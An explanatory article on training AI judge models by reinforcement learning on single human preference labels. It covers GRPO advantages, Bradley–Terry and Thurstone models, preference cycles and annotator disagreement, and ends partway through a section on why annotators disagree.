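# Training AI judges by reinforcement learning on noisy human preference labels

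## How is a judge trained on preference labels as if they were correct answers?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to answer requests in ways people find useful. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a separate procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is easy for some requests. If a mathematics problem has a known numerical answer, a short program can compare the model's final number with it. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it needs a stored answer, which most everyday requests don't have. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can easily verify.

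Developers fill this gap with people's choices. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. The recorded choice is a preference label. A training set holds many thousands of records, each with a prompt, response A, response B and a label of "A" or "B".

The older way to use these labels is to train a scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and one response and puts out a single number. The training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

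P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The model can represent an even split between two responses by giving them equal scores. Such models are still widely used. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) relies on them for open-ended tasks, where responses can't be verified automatically. Their drawback is that they give a score without reasons, which is why Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call them opaque in *RM-R1*.

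A judge, by contrast, is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, A or B. (Many papers call this a "generative reward model".) Developers hope that the written reasoning helps with hard comparisons and that people can inspect it afterwards. They use judges to rank models, to pick the best of several answers and to supply the reward when they train other models, so a judge's mistakes can affect all three. Writing out the reasoning also takes far more compute. Wang and colleagues estimate that one judgement takes more than 100 times as much as a score from a scalar reward model. Training on their full dataset took 30 node-hours for a scalar model and 3,264 for a judge, where a node is a machine with eight H100 processors.

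### One training step

For each training pair, a program puts the prompt and both responses into a template with instructions for the judge to compare the responses and end with a verdict in a fixed format. The main template for the RM-R1 judges also requires the judge to first classify the request as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning request, the judge solves the problem itself and checks the responses against its solution. For a chat request, it writes a list of weighted criteria and compares the responses on those.

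The judge then works through the same template several times. A language model picks each next word at random from likely continuations, so the attempts differ, and some may end in A and others in B. Each attempt, including its reasoning and verdict, is called a rollout. Eight rollouts per pair is typical for judges.

Next, a program extracts the verdict from each rollout and compares it with the preference label. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, write the rule down in its plainest form:

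R = 1 if the verdict equals the label, and R = 0 otherwise

This is the label-matching reward. It does not depend on the reasoning, so a rollout with careful arguments earns the same amount as one with absurd arguments if both end in the letter that the annotator chose.

The rewards then go to the algorithm that changes the model. The usual choice is group relative policy optimization, GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. Older algorithms trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on each question. GRPO does without it and takes the average of the group as the expectation. For G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

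Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the rollout (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives this same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. Two brakes keep the step small in the standard version. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty term grows as the model drifts away from a fixed reference copy of itself. Then the process moves on to the next pairs.

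When rewards are only 0 or 1, the formula reduces to something simple. If a share m of the rollouts matches the label, each matching rollout has an advantage of √((1−m)/m) and each of the others has −√(m/(1−m)). For groups of eight this gives:

| Rollouts that match the label | Advantage of each matching rollout | Advantage of each other rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
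| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| none or all | 0 | 0 |

A rollout with the rarer verdict always gets the stronger push. Suppose seven rollouts favour response A and one favours B. If the label is B, the one rollout favouring B has an advantage of +2.65, and the algorithm pushes the judge towards whatever that rollout contained. If the label comes from an annotator who preferred A, the advantages are the same size with the signs reversed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation causes this extra weight on questions where the rollouts nearly all agree. Some later variants of GRPO drop the division, but they learn less from questions that the model only occasionally gets right.

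When all eight rollouts agree, as in the last row of the table, the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, therefore sampled eight judgements per pair before reinforcement learning, kept only the pairs on which two to six judgements matched the label, and drew 5,000 training pairs from these. This is a sensible way to avoid wasted training if the judge's verdicts vary because the comparison is difficult. If they vary on the same pairs on which people disagree, the filter also raises the share of disputed labels in the training set.

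### A stored answer and a stored vote

This procedure is not specific to preferences. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies it to reasoning problems, with a reward of 1 if the model's output is equivalent to the stored answer and 0 otherwise, and the same advantage formula as above. Papers on judges also use the vocabulary of correct answers. Chen and colleagues define the label in the RM-R1 training data as the "ground truth", and the training objective is to maximise the share of verdicts that match it.

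A preference label differs from a correct answer in that it records one person's choice. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 sum to 5,050, so if an answer sheet lists 5,500, anyone can prove it wrong. Now suppose that 60 out of 100 parents prefer a funny bedtime story to a tender one. The preference probability, p, is the chance that a randomly chosen person from a stated population prefers response A to response B. Here it is 0.6, with the funny story as A. If the training set records the choice of one randomly chosen parent, the label has a 40% chance of naming the tender story. No one could prove that label wrong, because it accurately records what that parent preferred. A pair like this, with p well away from both 0 and 1, is called contested.

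The analogy with mathematics holds for part of the data. Many pairs contain a correct response and a false one, or a response that follows the instructions and one that ignores them, and nearly everyone would vote the same way on those. But the reward for agreeing with the label is exactly 1 for these pairs and for the two bedtime stories alike.

Judging also differs from mathematics in that there are only a few possible verdicts. A judge that picks the winner at random matches the label half the time, whereas a model that makes a mistake in a derivation rarely reaches the right number by luck, so a correct answer in mathematics is fairly good evidence of sound work. *VA-Judger* (2026), a judge for video clips with sound, is therefore trained with a reward that checks its scores on separate quality dimensions as well as its choice of winner, since a model may guess the winner while giving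 scores that do not support that choice.

GRPO has no built-in protection against bad labels. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced the algorithm in 2024, noted that methods at the time treated the reward signal as fully reliable. Mistakes in mathematics can be proved, yet the paper also reported that about 20% of the annotations are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked the steps of mathematical solutions.

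### The plain recipe: RM-R1 and RRM

In *S2J*, Sun and colleagues summarize the reward used by two projects from May 2025, RM-R1 and RRM, as 0/1. Both projects actually give +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Under GRPO this makes no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both scales into identical advantages. *S2J*'s own method gives 0.5 for the verdict and up to 0.5 for how well the judge solves the request itself.

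RM-R1 is a set of judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained them on a cleaned subset of Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public collection of preference pairs, together with pairs on code and mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the judges that started from ordinary chat models learned to imitate written reasoning from stronger models on slightly fewer than 9,000 examples. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts of this reasoning, and about a quarter of them reached a verdict that disagreed with the label, mostly on harder chat requests. The researchers counted these drafts as incorrect and gave each one, along with the label, to OpenAI's o3, which wrote new reasoning that reached the labeled verdict.

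This would be error correction on a mathematics problem, but it is less clear what happened on a chat request, where a strong model disagreed with a recorded vote and the procedure always treated the vote as correct. Some of those drafts were surely poor. Others may have agreed with a large minority of readers, or even with the majority, and in those cases the judge learned to imitate an argument that o3 had written for a conclusion fixed in advance.

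*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes RRM, a judge trained without the imitation stage. Training starts from models that DeepSeek had already taught to reason at length and relies on the reward alone, with no examples of how to judge. The judge must name a winner even when two responses are equally good. The training set has about 420,000 pairs, whose labels come from different sources. About 80,000 pairs come from the Skywork collection and 80,000 from Tülu 3, another public collection. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled a further 80,000. For the remaining 180,000, the researchers took questions with checkable answers and paired a response that a rule-based program had marked correct with one it had marked incorrect. A "preference label" may therefore reflect a person's opinion, a model's opinion or a program's check of an answer, and the reward treats all three alike. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter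 judge, training drew on the Skywork pairs five times as heavily as on each of the other sources.

### J1: both orders, and pairs with a built-in loser

Judges are known to have position bias, meaning that their verdict changes when the two responses swap places. To counter this, *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a consistency reward to the label-matching reward, which is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Both orders of every pair go in the same training batch, and the consistency reward is 1 only if the judge picks the correct response in both. A judge that always chooses the first response would get the label-matching reward half the time but never the consistency reward.

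J1 also differs from the other recipes in that its 22,000 training pairs involve no human votes. For 5,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the worse response is one with a wrong final answer. For 17,000 requests that users typed into a chatbot, drawn from the WildChat collection, a language model writes a distorted version of the request and then answers that version. Its answer becomes the worse response to the original request. Whitehouse and colleagues say that this converts even subjective requests into tasks with a verifiable reward.

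The label here comes from how the pair was made. An answer to a slightly different question will usually be worse, so p is probably close to 1 for most of these pairs. That removes much of the noise from disagreement among annotators, but it also gives the judge little practice on the comparisons that divide people, where both responses address the request and differ in tone, emphasis or length. The label can also be wrong, since a distorted request can sometimes produce a good answer to the original one.

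### The HelpSteer3 judge: paid for coming close

The judge that Wang and colleagues trained on their own HelpSteer3-Preference data has a different kind of reward. Their annotators said how much better one response was, on a scale that runs from "much better" through "slightly better" in each direction, and the team averaged several annotators' ratings after filtering. The judge has to predict three numbers: a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response, and a ranking from 1 (the first response is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). Its reward for a pair is

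R = −100·F − |h₁ − H₁| − |h₂ − H₂| − |k − K|

where h₁, h₂ and k are the judge's two helpfulness scores and its ranking, H₁, H₂ and K are the corresponding human values, and F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 if it does not. The best possible reward is zero, for a perfect prediction. Training used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and a light penalty for drift from the starting model.

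A hypothetical example shows how this reward differs from label matching. Suppose the human scores are 4 and 3 and the human ranking is 3, meaning the first response is slightly better. One rollout predicts scores of 4 and 4 and a ranking of 4, meaning the second response is slightly better. This rollout predicts the wrong winner and loses 2 points. Another rollout predicts scores of 5 and 2 and a ranking of 1, which is the right winner but exaggerates the gap, so it loses 4 points. The label-matching reward would be 0 for the first rollout and 1 for the second.

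This reward keeps information that an A or B label alone loses, and it penalizes the judge for overstating small differences. But it still rewards the judge for matching a stored value, which for each pair is one rounded number built from the three ratings that agree most. A ranking of "slightly better" therefore gives the same target whether every annotator saw a small difference or the filter first removed the rating of someone who preferred the other response.

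### How standard the approach is in late 2026

In September 2026, Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, called reinforcement learning with a single reward for a correct verdict "the dominant approach to train LLM judges". They had some reason to present it as dominant because they were proposing a rival method, but other papers from the same months mostly support the claim. Many judges, however, are trained without reinforcement learning. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) surveys open judges and lists five general-purpose ones trained purely by imitation, either of a stronger model or of human votes. It lists JudgeLRM, J1 and PaTaRM as trained with GRPO, and SFR-Judge as trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of better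 and worse outputs.

Newer recipes tend to add something to the label-matching reward but still treat the label as correct. RightDiff (Chen and colleagues, November 2026) multiplies the 0/1 reward by a score for how well the judge's stated reasons fit reference evidence, so a rollout with the wrong verdict according to the label earns zero even if its reasons are excellent. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced DeCert, which uses imitation and DPO on HelpSteer3 labels. DeCert also grades the reasoning, but its scoring formula always ranks judgements that match the label above those that don't. If all the sampled judgements for a pair contradict the label, DeCert drops the pair from the training data.

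In August, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in *JudgePanel*. They had panels of strong models debate 20,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous chatbot answers, and kept only the roughly 8,500 debates whose final verdict matched the user's vote. The verdict could also be a tie, which makes a match harder than in a two-way choice, but the procedure still discarded more than half of the debates as incorrect, each because of a single user's vote. The reinforcement learning that followed used a graded reward for the outcome, along with rewards for the quality of discussion, efficiency and format, but the vote still defined the correct outcome.

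The same pattern appears in judges of other media. *VA-Judger* describes its reward for agreement with human choices between clips as both "human-grounded" and "verifiable". A few projects do allow for disagreement. *DramaChain Bench* (2026), which trains judges of short video dramas, uses the mean of human scores as its target and gives less weight to labels on which raters disagreed strongly, or leaves them out. *CoTTAGE* (2026), a judge of computer-generated audio, replaces the 0/1 match with a probability. The judge scores each clip several times, and a statistical model uses the scores and their spread to estimate the probability that one clip beats the other. The reward depends on that probability, so it is more moderate when the scores leave the winner uncertain. The human target, however, is 1 for whichever clip has the higher average listener rating and 0.5 only for an exact tie,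 so a lead of a tenth of a point is treated as just as certain as a lead of two points.

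## What does a single preference label measure?

Psychologists worked with pairwise comparisons long before anyone trained an AI judge on them. Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* described how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample or a child's drawing, using only people's judgments of which of two samples is better.

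To explain why people change their answers when they see the same pair again, Thurstone supposed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. These impressions vary around a typical value, more widely for an ambiguous sample than for a clear one. Someone comparing two samples picks the one that seems better at that moment. On this account, a preference label for two AI responses records which one seemed better to one person on one occasion. It doesn't record how much better that response seemed or how often the person would choose the other one if asked again.

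### From a score gap to a vote

Thurstone's law connects the typical impressions with the share of votes that each sample gets:

S_A − S_B = z · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the typical impressions, and σ_A and σ_B are their spreads. z is the share of votes for A, converted into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% gives 0 and 84% gives about 1. The correlation r allows for impressions that move together, as when a reader in a generous mood thinks better of both samples.

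The equation has too many unknowns to solve, because every new pair can add a new r. Thurstone therefore described five cases, most of which add simplifying assumptions. The simplest, Case V, sets r to zero and treats all spreads as equal, though Thurstone warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test. A companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, uses an example with three samples of unequal spread to show that a vote share alone does not determine the size of the score gap. One gap in the example is one and a half times the other, yet both produce a 71% majority, because the larger gap lies between samples whose impressions vary more.

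The Bradley–Terry model, which most scalar reward models use, has no separate spreads. In its original form each item has a positive "worth", π, and

P(A preferred to B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If the score is the logarithm of the worth, this becomes the formula for scalar reward models. Ralph Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with first proposing the model, in 1929, for chess players. The model differs from Thurstone's Case V only in the curve that converts a score gap into a probability, as Yamasaki (2026) explains in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*. The two curves give very similar results in practice, but both may be wrong, and Yamasaki improved predictions of sports results by fitting the curve to the data.

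Suppose response A has a score of 1.9 and response B a score of 1.1. The gap of 0.8 gives a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69 that an annotator chooses A, and 0.31 that they choose B. One annotator compares the pair once, and the dataset records only that choice, not the size of the gap.

Inferring the gap from a recorded vote is much harder. An "A" vote is 2.2 times as likely if A leads by 0.8 as it is if B leads by 0.8, so it shifts even odds between those two possibilities to only 2.2 to 1. A single vote also doesn't give a sensible estimate of the gap. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that the usual training loss, applied to one pair, is lowest at a gap of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of votes for A. This is finite only if some votes go each way, so the best-fitting gap for a lone "A" is infinite. With 100 votes, 69 of them for A, the estimate is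 0.8, but sampling error leaves gaps from about 0.4 to 1.3 plausible.

In practice, scores draw on votes from many pairs. Bradley describes a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. Tasters never compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but they compared both with versions 1 and 2. The fitted worths, 0.229 for version 3 and 0.143 for version 4, imply that 62% of tasters would prefer version 3. A scalar reward model can also apply what it learned from one response to a similar one that no annotator has seen.

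### Ties and the wording of the question

Both models, in their basic form, require a winner every time. Yet a reader may find two responses equally good, and an annotator who has to choose anyway may pick almost at random. Statisticians have proposed two standard ways to keep ties in the data. Rao and Kupper added a threshold in 1967, so that people report a tie when the difference between their impressions is too small to notice. In 1970 Davidson gave ties their own term:

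P(A preferred to B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

ν sets how common ties are, and ties are most likely when the two worths are equal. With ν at 0.5 and the same score gap of 0.8, 56% of people choose A, 25% choose B and 19% call it a tie. Among those with a preference, A still gets 69%. If the form offers no tie option and the undecided split evenly, A's share falls to 65%. A small change to the form can therefore change p even when nobody's opinion has changed. Bradley reports that the two tie models give very similar results, so leaving out the tie option probably matters more than the choice of model.

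The label also depends on the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short journeys by a vehicle in a simple game with known rewards. People could judge a journey by the points it collected or by the quality of its decisions, and the two standards could favor different journeys. Training people to apply a particular standard made their choices follow it closely. Changing only the wording of the question had an effect for some standards and settings but not others. The study did not use AI text, but "which response is better?" leaves at least as much room for interpretation. The preference probability p therefore depends on both the question and the population asked.

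### Can one scale hold the answers?

Giving each response a single score strongly constrains the preferences among any three responses. If A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.8, then A leads C by 1.6, and 83% of people should prefer A to C. Bradley's taste test passes a check of this kind, since predicted and observed votes differed by no more than chance would often produce. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it failed, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. The check requires items that appear in several pairs, so it can't be run on a dataset where every response appears only once.

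Kendall and Babington Smith proposed a simpler test in 1940 that counts circular triads, in which someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible. For n items, T_max is n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even and n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd. The University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces their example of a dog choosing between six foods. The dog's choices contained five circular triads out of a possible eight, which gives a coefficient of 0.375. Random choices would also contain five on average.

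Four of the five circular triads come from one choice, so they are weak evidence that the dog lacked preferences. The dog chose meat over biscuit, chocolate, pear and cheese, and chose each of those four over apple, but chose apple over meat. Reversing that last choice leaves one circular triad and raises the coefficient to 0.875. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) makes the same objection with a more extreme example. In a ranking of 102 items, reversing a single pair can create one cycle or a hundred, depending on how far apart the two items are.

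People don't always make the same choice twice, so a cycle in single choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) may be due to chance. Researchers therefore repeat each comparison and define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as the larger of the first two rates. Both hold in any model, including Bradley–Terry, that gives each item one score and treats the probability of a win as an increasing function of the difference in scores.

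Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed an experiment to produce violations of even the weak condition. It used five gambles, with prizes falling from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances only as a black sector on a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Eight of 18 students showed signs of this in a first session and returned for five weekly sessions, in which they faced each pair 20 times in total. One of them chose the higher prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbours but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity significantly at the 5%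 level. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their choices had satisfied it.

The experiment used gambles and participants selected to produce cycles, so it shows that such cycles can occur but gives little evidence of how common they are. Readers comparing AI responses could plausibly have the same habit, overlooking small differences in accuracy and picking the more pleasant answer, but picking the more accurate one when the difference is too big to ignore.

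Tversky's interpretation is disputed. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to the statistical analysis, which did not allow participants to have different true orders of preference. Regenwetter and colleagues object to the weak condition itself. They describe an academic adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearest of three meeting places. Over the term, the adviser chooses the first place over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each two thirds of the time. But the adviser's ranking is consistent on any given day.

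Choice probabilities produced by a mixture of consistent rankings must satisfy the triangle inequality, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1. The adviser's choices exactly meet this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. For Tversky's participant described above, the highest such sum is 1.15, which exceeds the limit by less than the sampling error of about 0.17 for 20 choices per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and found violations about as rarely as chance would produce them. On that evidence, people whose choices seem circular may often be switching between consistent rankings.

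### Majorities that form a cycle

Replace the adviser's three days with three groups of people and the cycle becomes a property of a population. Suppose three responses explain how vaccines work. Response A is brief, B uses an analogy and C gives technical detail. The readers fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in a hurry | A | B | C |
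| Curious beginners | B | C | A |
| Biology students | C | A | B |

The hurried readers and the students prefer A to B, so A wins that comparison with two thirds of the votes. B beats C by the same margin, with the votes of the hurried readers and the beginners, and C beats A with the votes of the beginners and the students. Every reader has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

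No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of votes for each pair gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for a population with no preferences. Even the best fixed rankings, such as A, B, C, get one majority wrong and agree with only 56% of individual votes on average.

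A judge that reads two responses together doesn't have this constraint. It can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and so agree with 67% of the votes. But if developers want the best of the three, the result depends on the order of comparison. If the judge compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C wins. Starting with B and C makes A the final winner, and starting with C and A makes it B. Circular verdicts may also come from inconsistency in the judge, and developers can't identify the cause from the verdicts alone.

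Scores can disagree with majority preferences even when those preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each rival, but B averages 70%, with 40% against A and 100% against C. If every pair receives the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score. An and colleagues liken this to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average performance against all the others. B may be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. But a scalar reward model and a pairwise judge trained on the same votes could correctly pick different winners.

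It is less clear how often real opinions about AI responses form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, any three responses have at least a fixed, nonzero chance of forming a majority cycle, so at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The proof treats separate groups of three as independent draws. Real responses often differ in ways that nearly everyone judges alike, such as correctness, which should make cycles rarer. The possibility of cycles still matters in practice because public leaderboards such as LM Arena rank AI models by Bradley–Terry scores. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) warn that cycles can bias such rankings, and propose estimating the pairwise probabilities first and then choosing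 how to turn them into a ranking.

### Hesitation and division

The adviser and the three groups of readers produce the same vote shares for different reasons. This ambiguity also affects single pairs, where it matters more because it can arise without a cycle. Suppose that on one pair everyone wavers and would pick A on 60% of occasions, while on another pair 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. If a thousand people are asked once about each pair, A gets about 600 votes on both.

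| | Everyone wavers 60/40 | 60% firmly prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| The same person gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |

The second row of figures means that hiring more annotators doesn't help. More people give a better estimate of p, but the votes look the same in both cases however many there are. Only repeated judgements by the same people separate the two. If q is the chance that a particular person picks A, and V is the variance of q across the population, then

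chance of the same answer twice = p² + (1 − p)² + 2V

V is zero when everyone has the same probability of choosing a given response, and it reaches its maximum, p(1 − p), when everyone is certain, which makes the whole expression equal 1. Most contested pairs presumably fall between these extremes. The formula assumes that people judge afresh the second time. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes opinions look firmer than they are. Tversky mixed in irrelevant gambles to prevent this.

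Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment applied most directly to one observer who judges each pair many times. Thurstone wrote that it was safe to extend the law to a group whose members each judge once, if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Responses that differ in length, humour or political slant seem likely to split readers in this way.

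Bradley gives the results of a small taste test in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and diets 2 and 3 in seven each. The second chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the judges in only 2 of 100 such experiments. When the votes are pooled, however, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, a spread that chance alone would match or exceed more than half the time. An analyst with only the pooled votes would therefore conclude that diet hardly affects the taste.

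The distinction also affects what a label is useful for. If readers are hesitating between two responses, a second look or a fact check may settle the matter, and a judge that picks the more popular response serves everyone slightly better than a coin toss. But when readers have firm preferences and split 60/40, the same judge always gives the 40% minority the response they reject.

### Do people repeat their choices about AI responses?

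The evidence so far is limited. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses that differed in how an AI assistant used its memory of them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. People who picked their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice in 68% of comparisons, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This calculation is rough, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a change. With so few people, the true rate of repeated choices could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

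Choices that participants had first marked as "slightly better" were less stable, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better". The strength of a stated preference therefore gives some indication of how hesitant the person was, which is an argument for collecting graded labels like those in HelpSteer3-Preference. It doesn't show whether people disagree with each other, since two people can each find a different response much better.

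In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but the correlation between annotators was only 0.45 for similarity of meaning and 0.69 for similarity of form. The disagreement seems to come more from annotators holding different opinions than from their being unsure, though judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better response.

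*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified people's preferences were often inconsistent and circular when they compared complex, high-quality AI responses, and concludes that people struggle to maintain consistent preferences. However, the study gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators. This kept memory from affecting the results, but it also means that two people with firm and opposite views would count as inconsistent. The figures therefore mix disagreement between people with inconsistency within one person, and can't show how much individuals wavered.

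Labels written by AI models raise the same question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines language models whose repeated forced choices form cycles. A mixture of several consistent orderings predicts these choices better than a single ordering does, much as with the adviser. When GPT-4o labelled 80,000 pairs for the RRM judge, each label may have depended on which of several orderings the model was following at the time.

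## How often do annotators disagree, and how accurate can a judge be?

Measuring disagreement between people takes at least two votes on the same pair, and many preference datasets have only one. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from 2022, has 169,352 comparisons with one annotator per prompt. PRISM, a later dataset with a much more varied group of annotators, also has one per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives these counts and presents its own dataset, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people chose among four responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The evidence on disagreement therefore comes from the smaller number of projects that collected several votes on the same responses.

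### Agreement between two people

The simplest measure of agreement is the chance that two people who judged the same pair gave the same answer. Three recent studies measured it with experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) had professionals compare an AI-made version with a human-made version of work from their own occupation, such as slide decks and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao et al., 2025) asked 203 travel experts to compare itineraries for destinations they knew. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch et al., 2026) had professional designers compare AI-generated posters, logos and other graphics.

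| Study | Votes per pair | Answers allowed | Selection of pairs | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 3 | Either version, or a tie | Only tasks that an automated grader could also handle | 70.8% |
| Qu and colleagues | 3 | Either plan, or no winner | Only plans that passed checks of format and common sense | 71.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 | Either design, no ties | None | 57.6% (calculated from the vote splits) |

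Ties make agreement rates hard to compare. Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. On this measure, two graders choosing at random among the three answers would score 56% on average, compared with 50% if ties weren't allowed.

Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

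Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Qu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.54 for their 71.7% agreement, which implies chance agreement of about 38%. On a form with two equally popular answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 71.7% would give a kappa of 0.43.

On graded scales, most projects measure agreement with a weighted kappa. This is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same pair to the average squared difference after shuffling the ratings among pairs. Two people who prefer the same response but disagree on whether it is "much better" or "slightly better" therefore lower kappa much less than two people who each rate a different response "much better".

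Agreement also depends on which responses people see. In GDPval it was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Synthetic speech shows the same pattern. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) split each pair's listeners into random halves and compared each half's majority preference. The two matched 81% of the time on older recordings with audible defects, but only 53% on clean commercial speech. If text follows this pattern, better models will produce more pairs that annotators disagree on, at least on tasks where both responses are correct.

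A dataset can also hide disagreement if the responses people choose between are too similar. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that people differed widely in the values they preferred in responses. But when they sampled four responses from a single model, most sets contained no response reflecting traditional values, so a person who wanted such a response could not have chosen one.

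In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators relabelled pairs that already had human labels. Without AI tools, they matched the original labels 81% of the time on one measure and 76% on another. An AI model with human guidance and relevant labelled examples reached 93% and 84%. The examples may have helped the model identify the better answers, or taught it the original annotators' conventions.

### Why annotators disagree

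A developer needs to know whether dissenting votes are mistakes before treating them that way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual votes behind two datasets for which only combined labels had been published.

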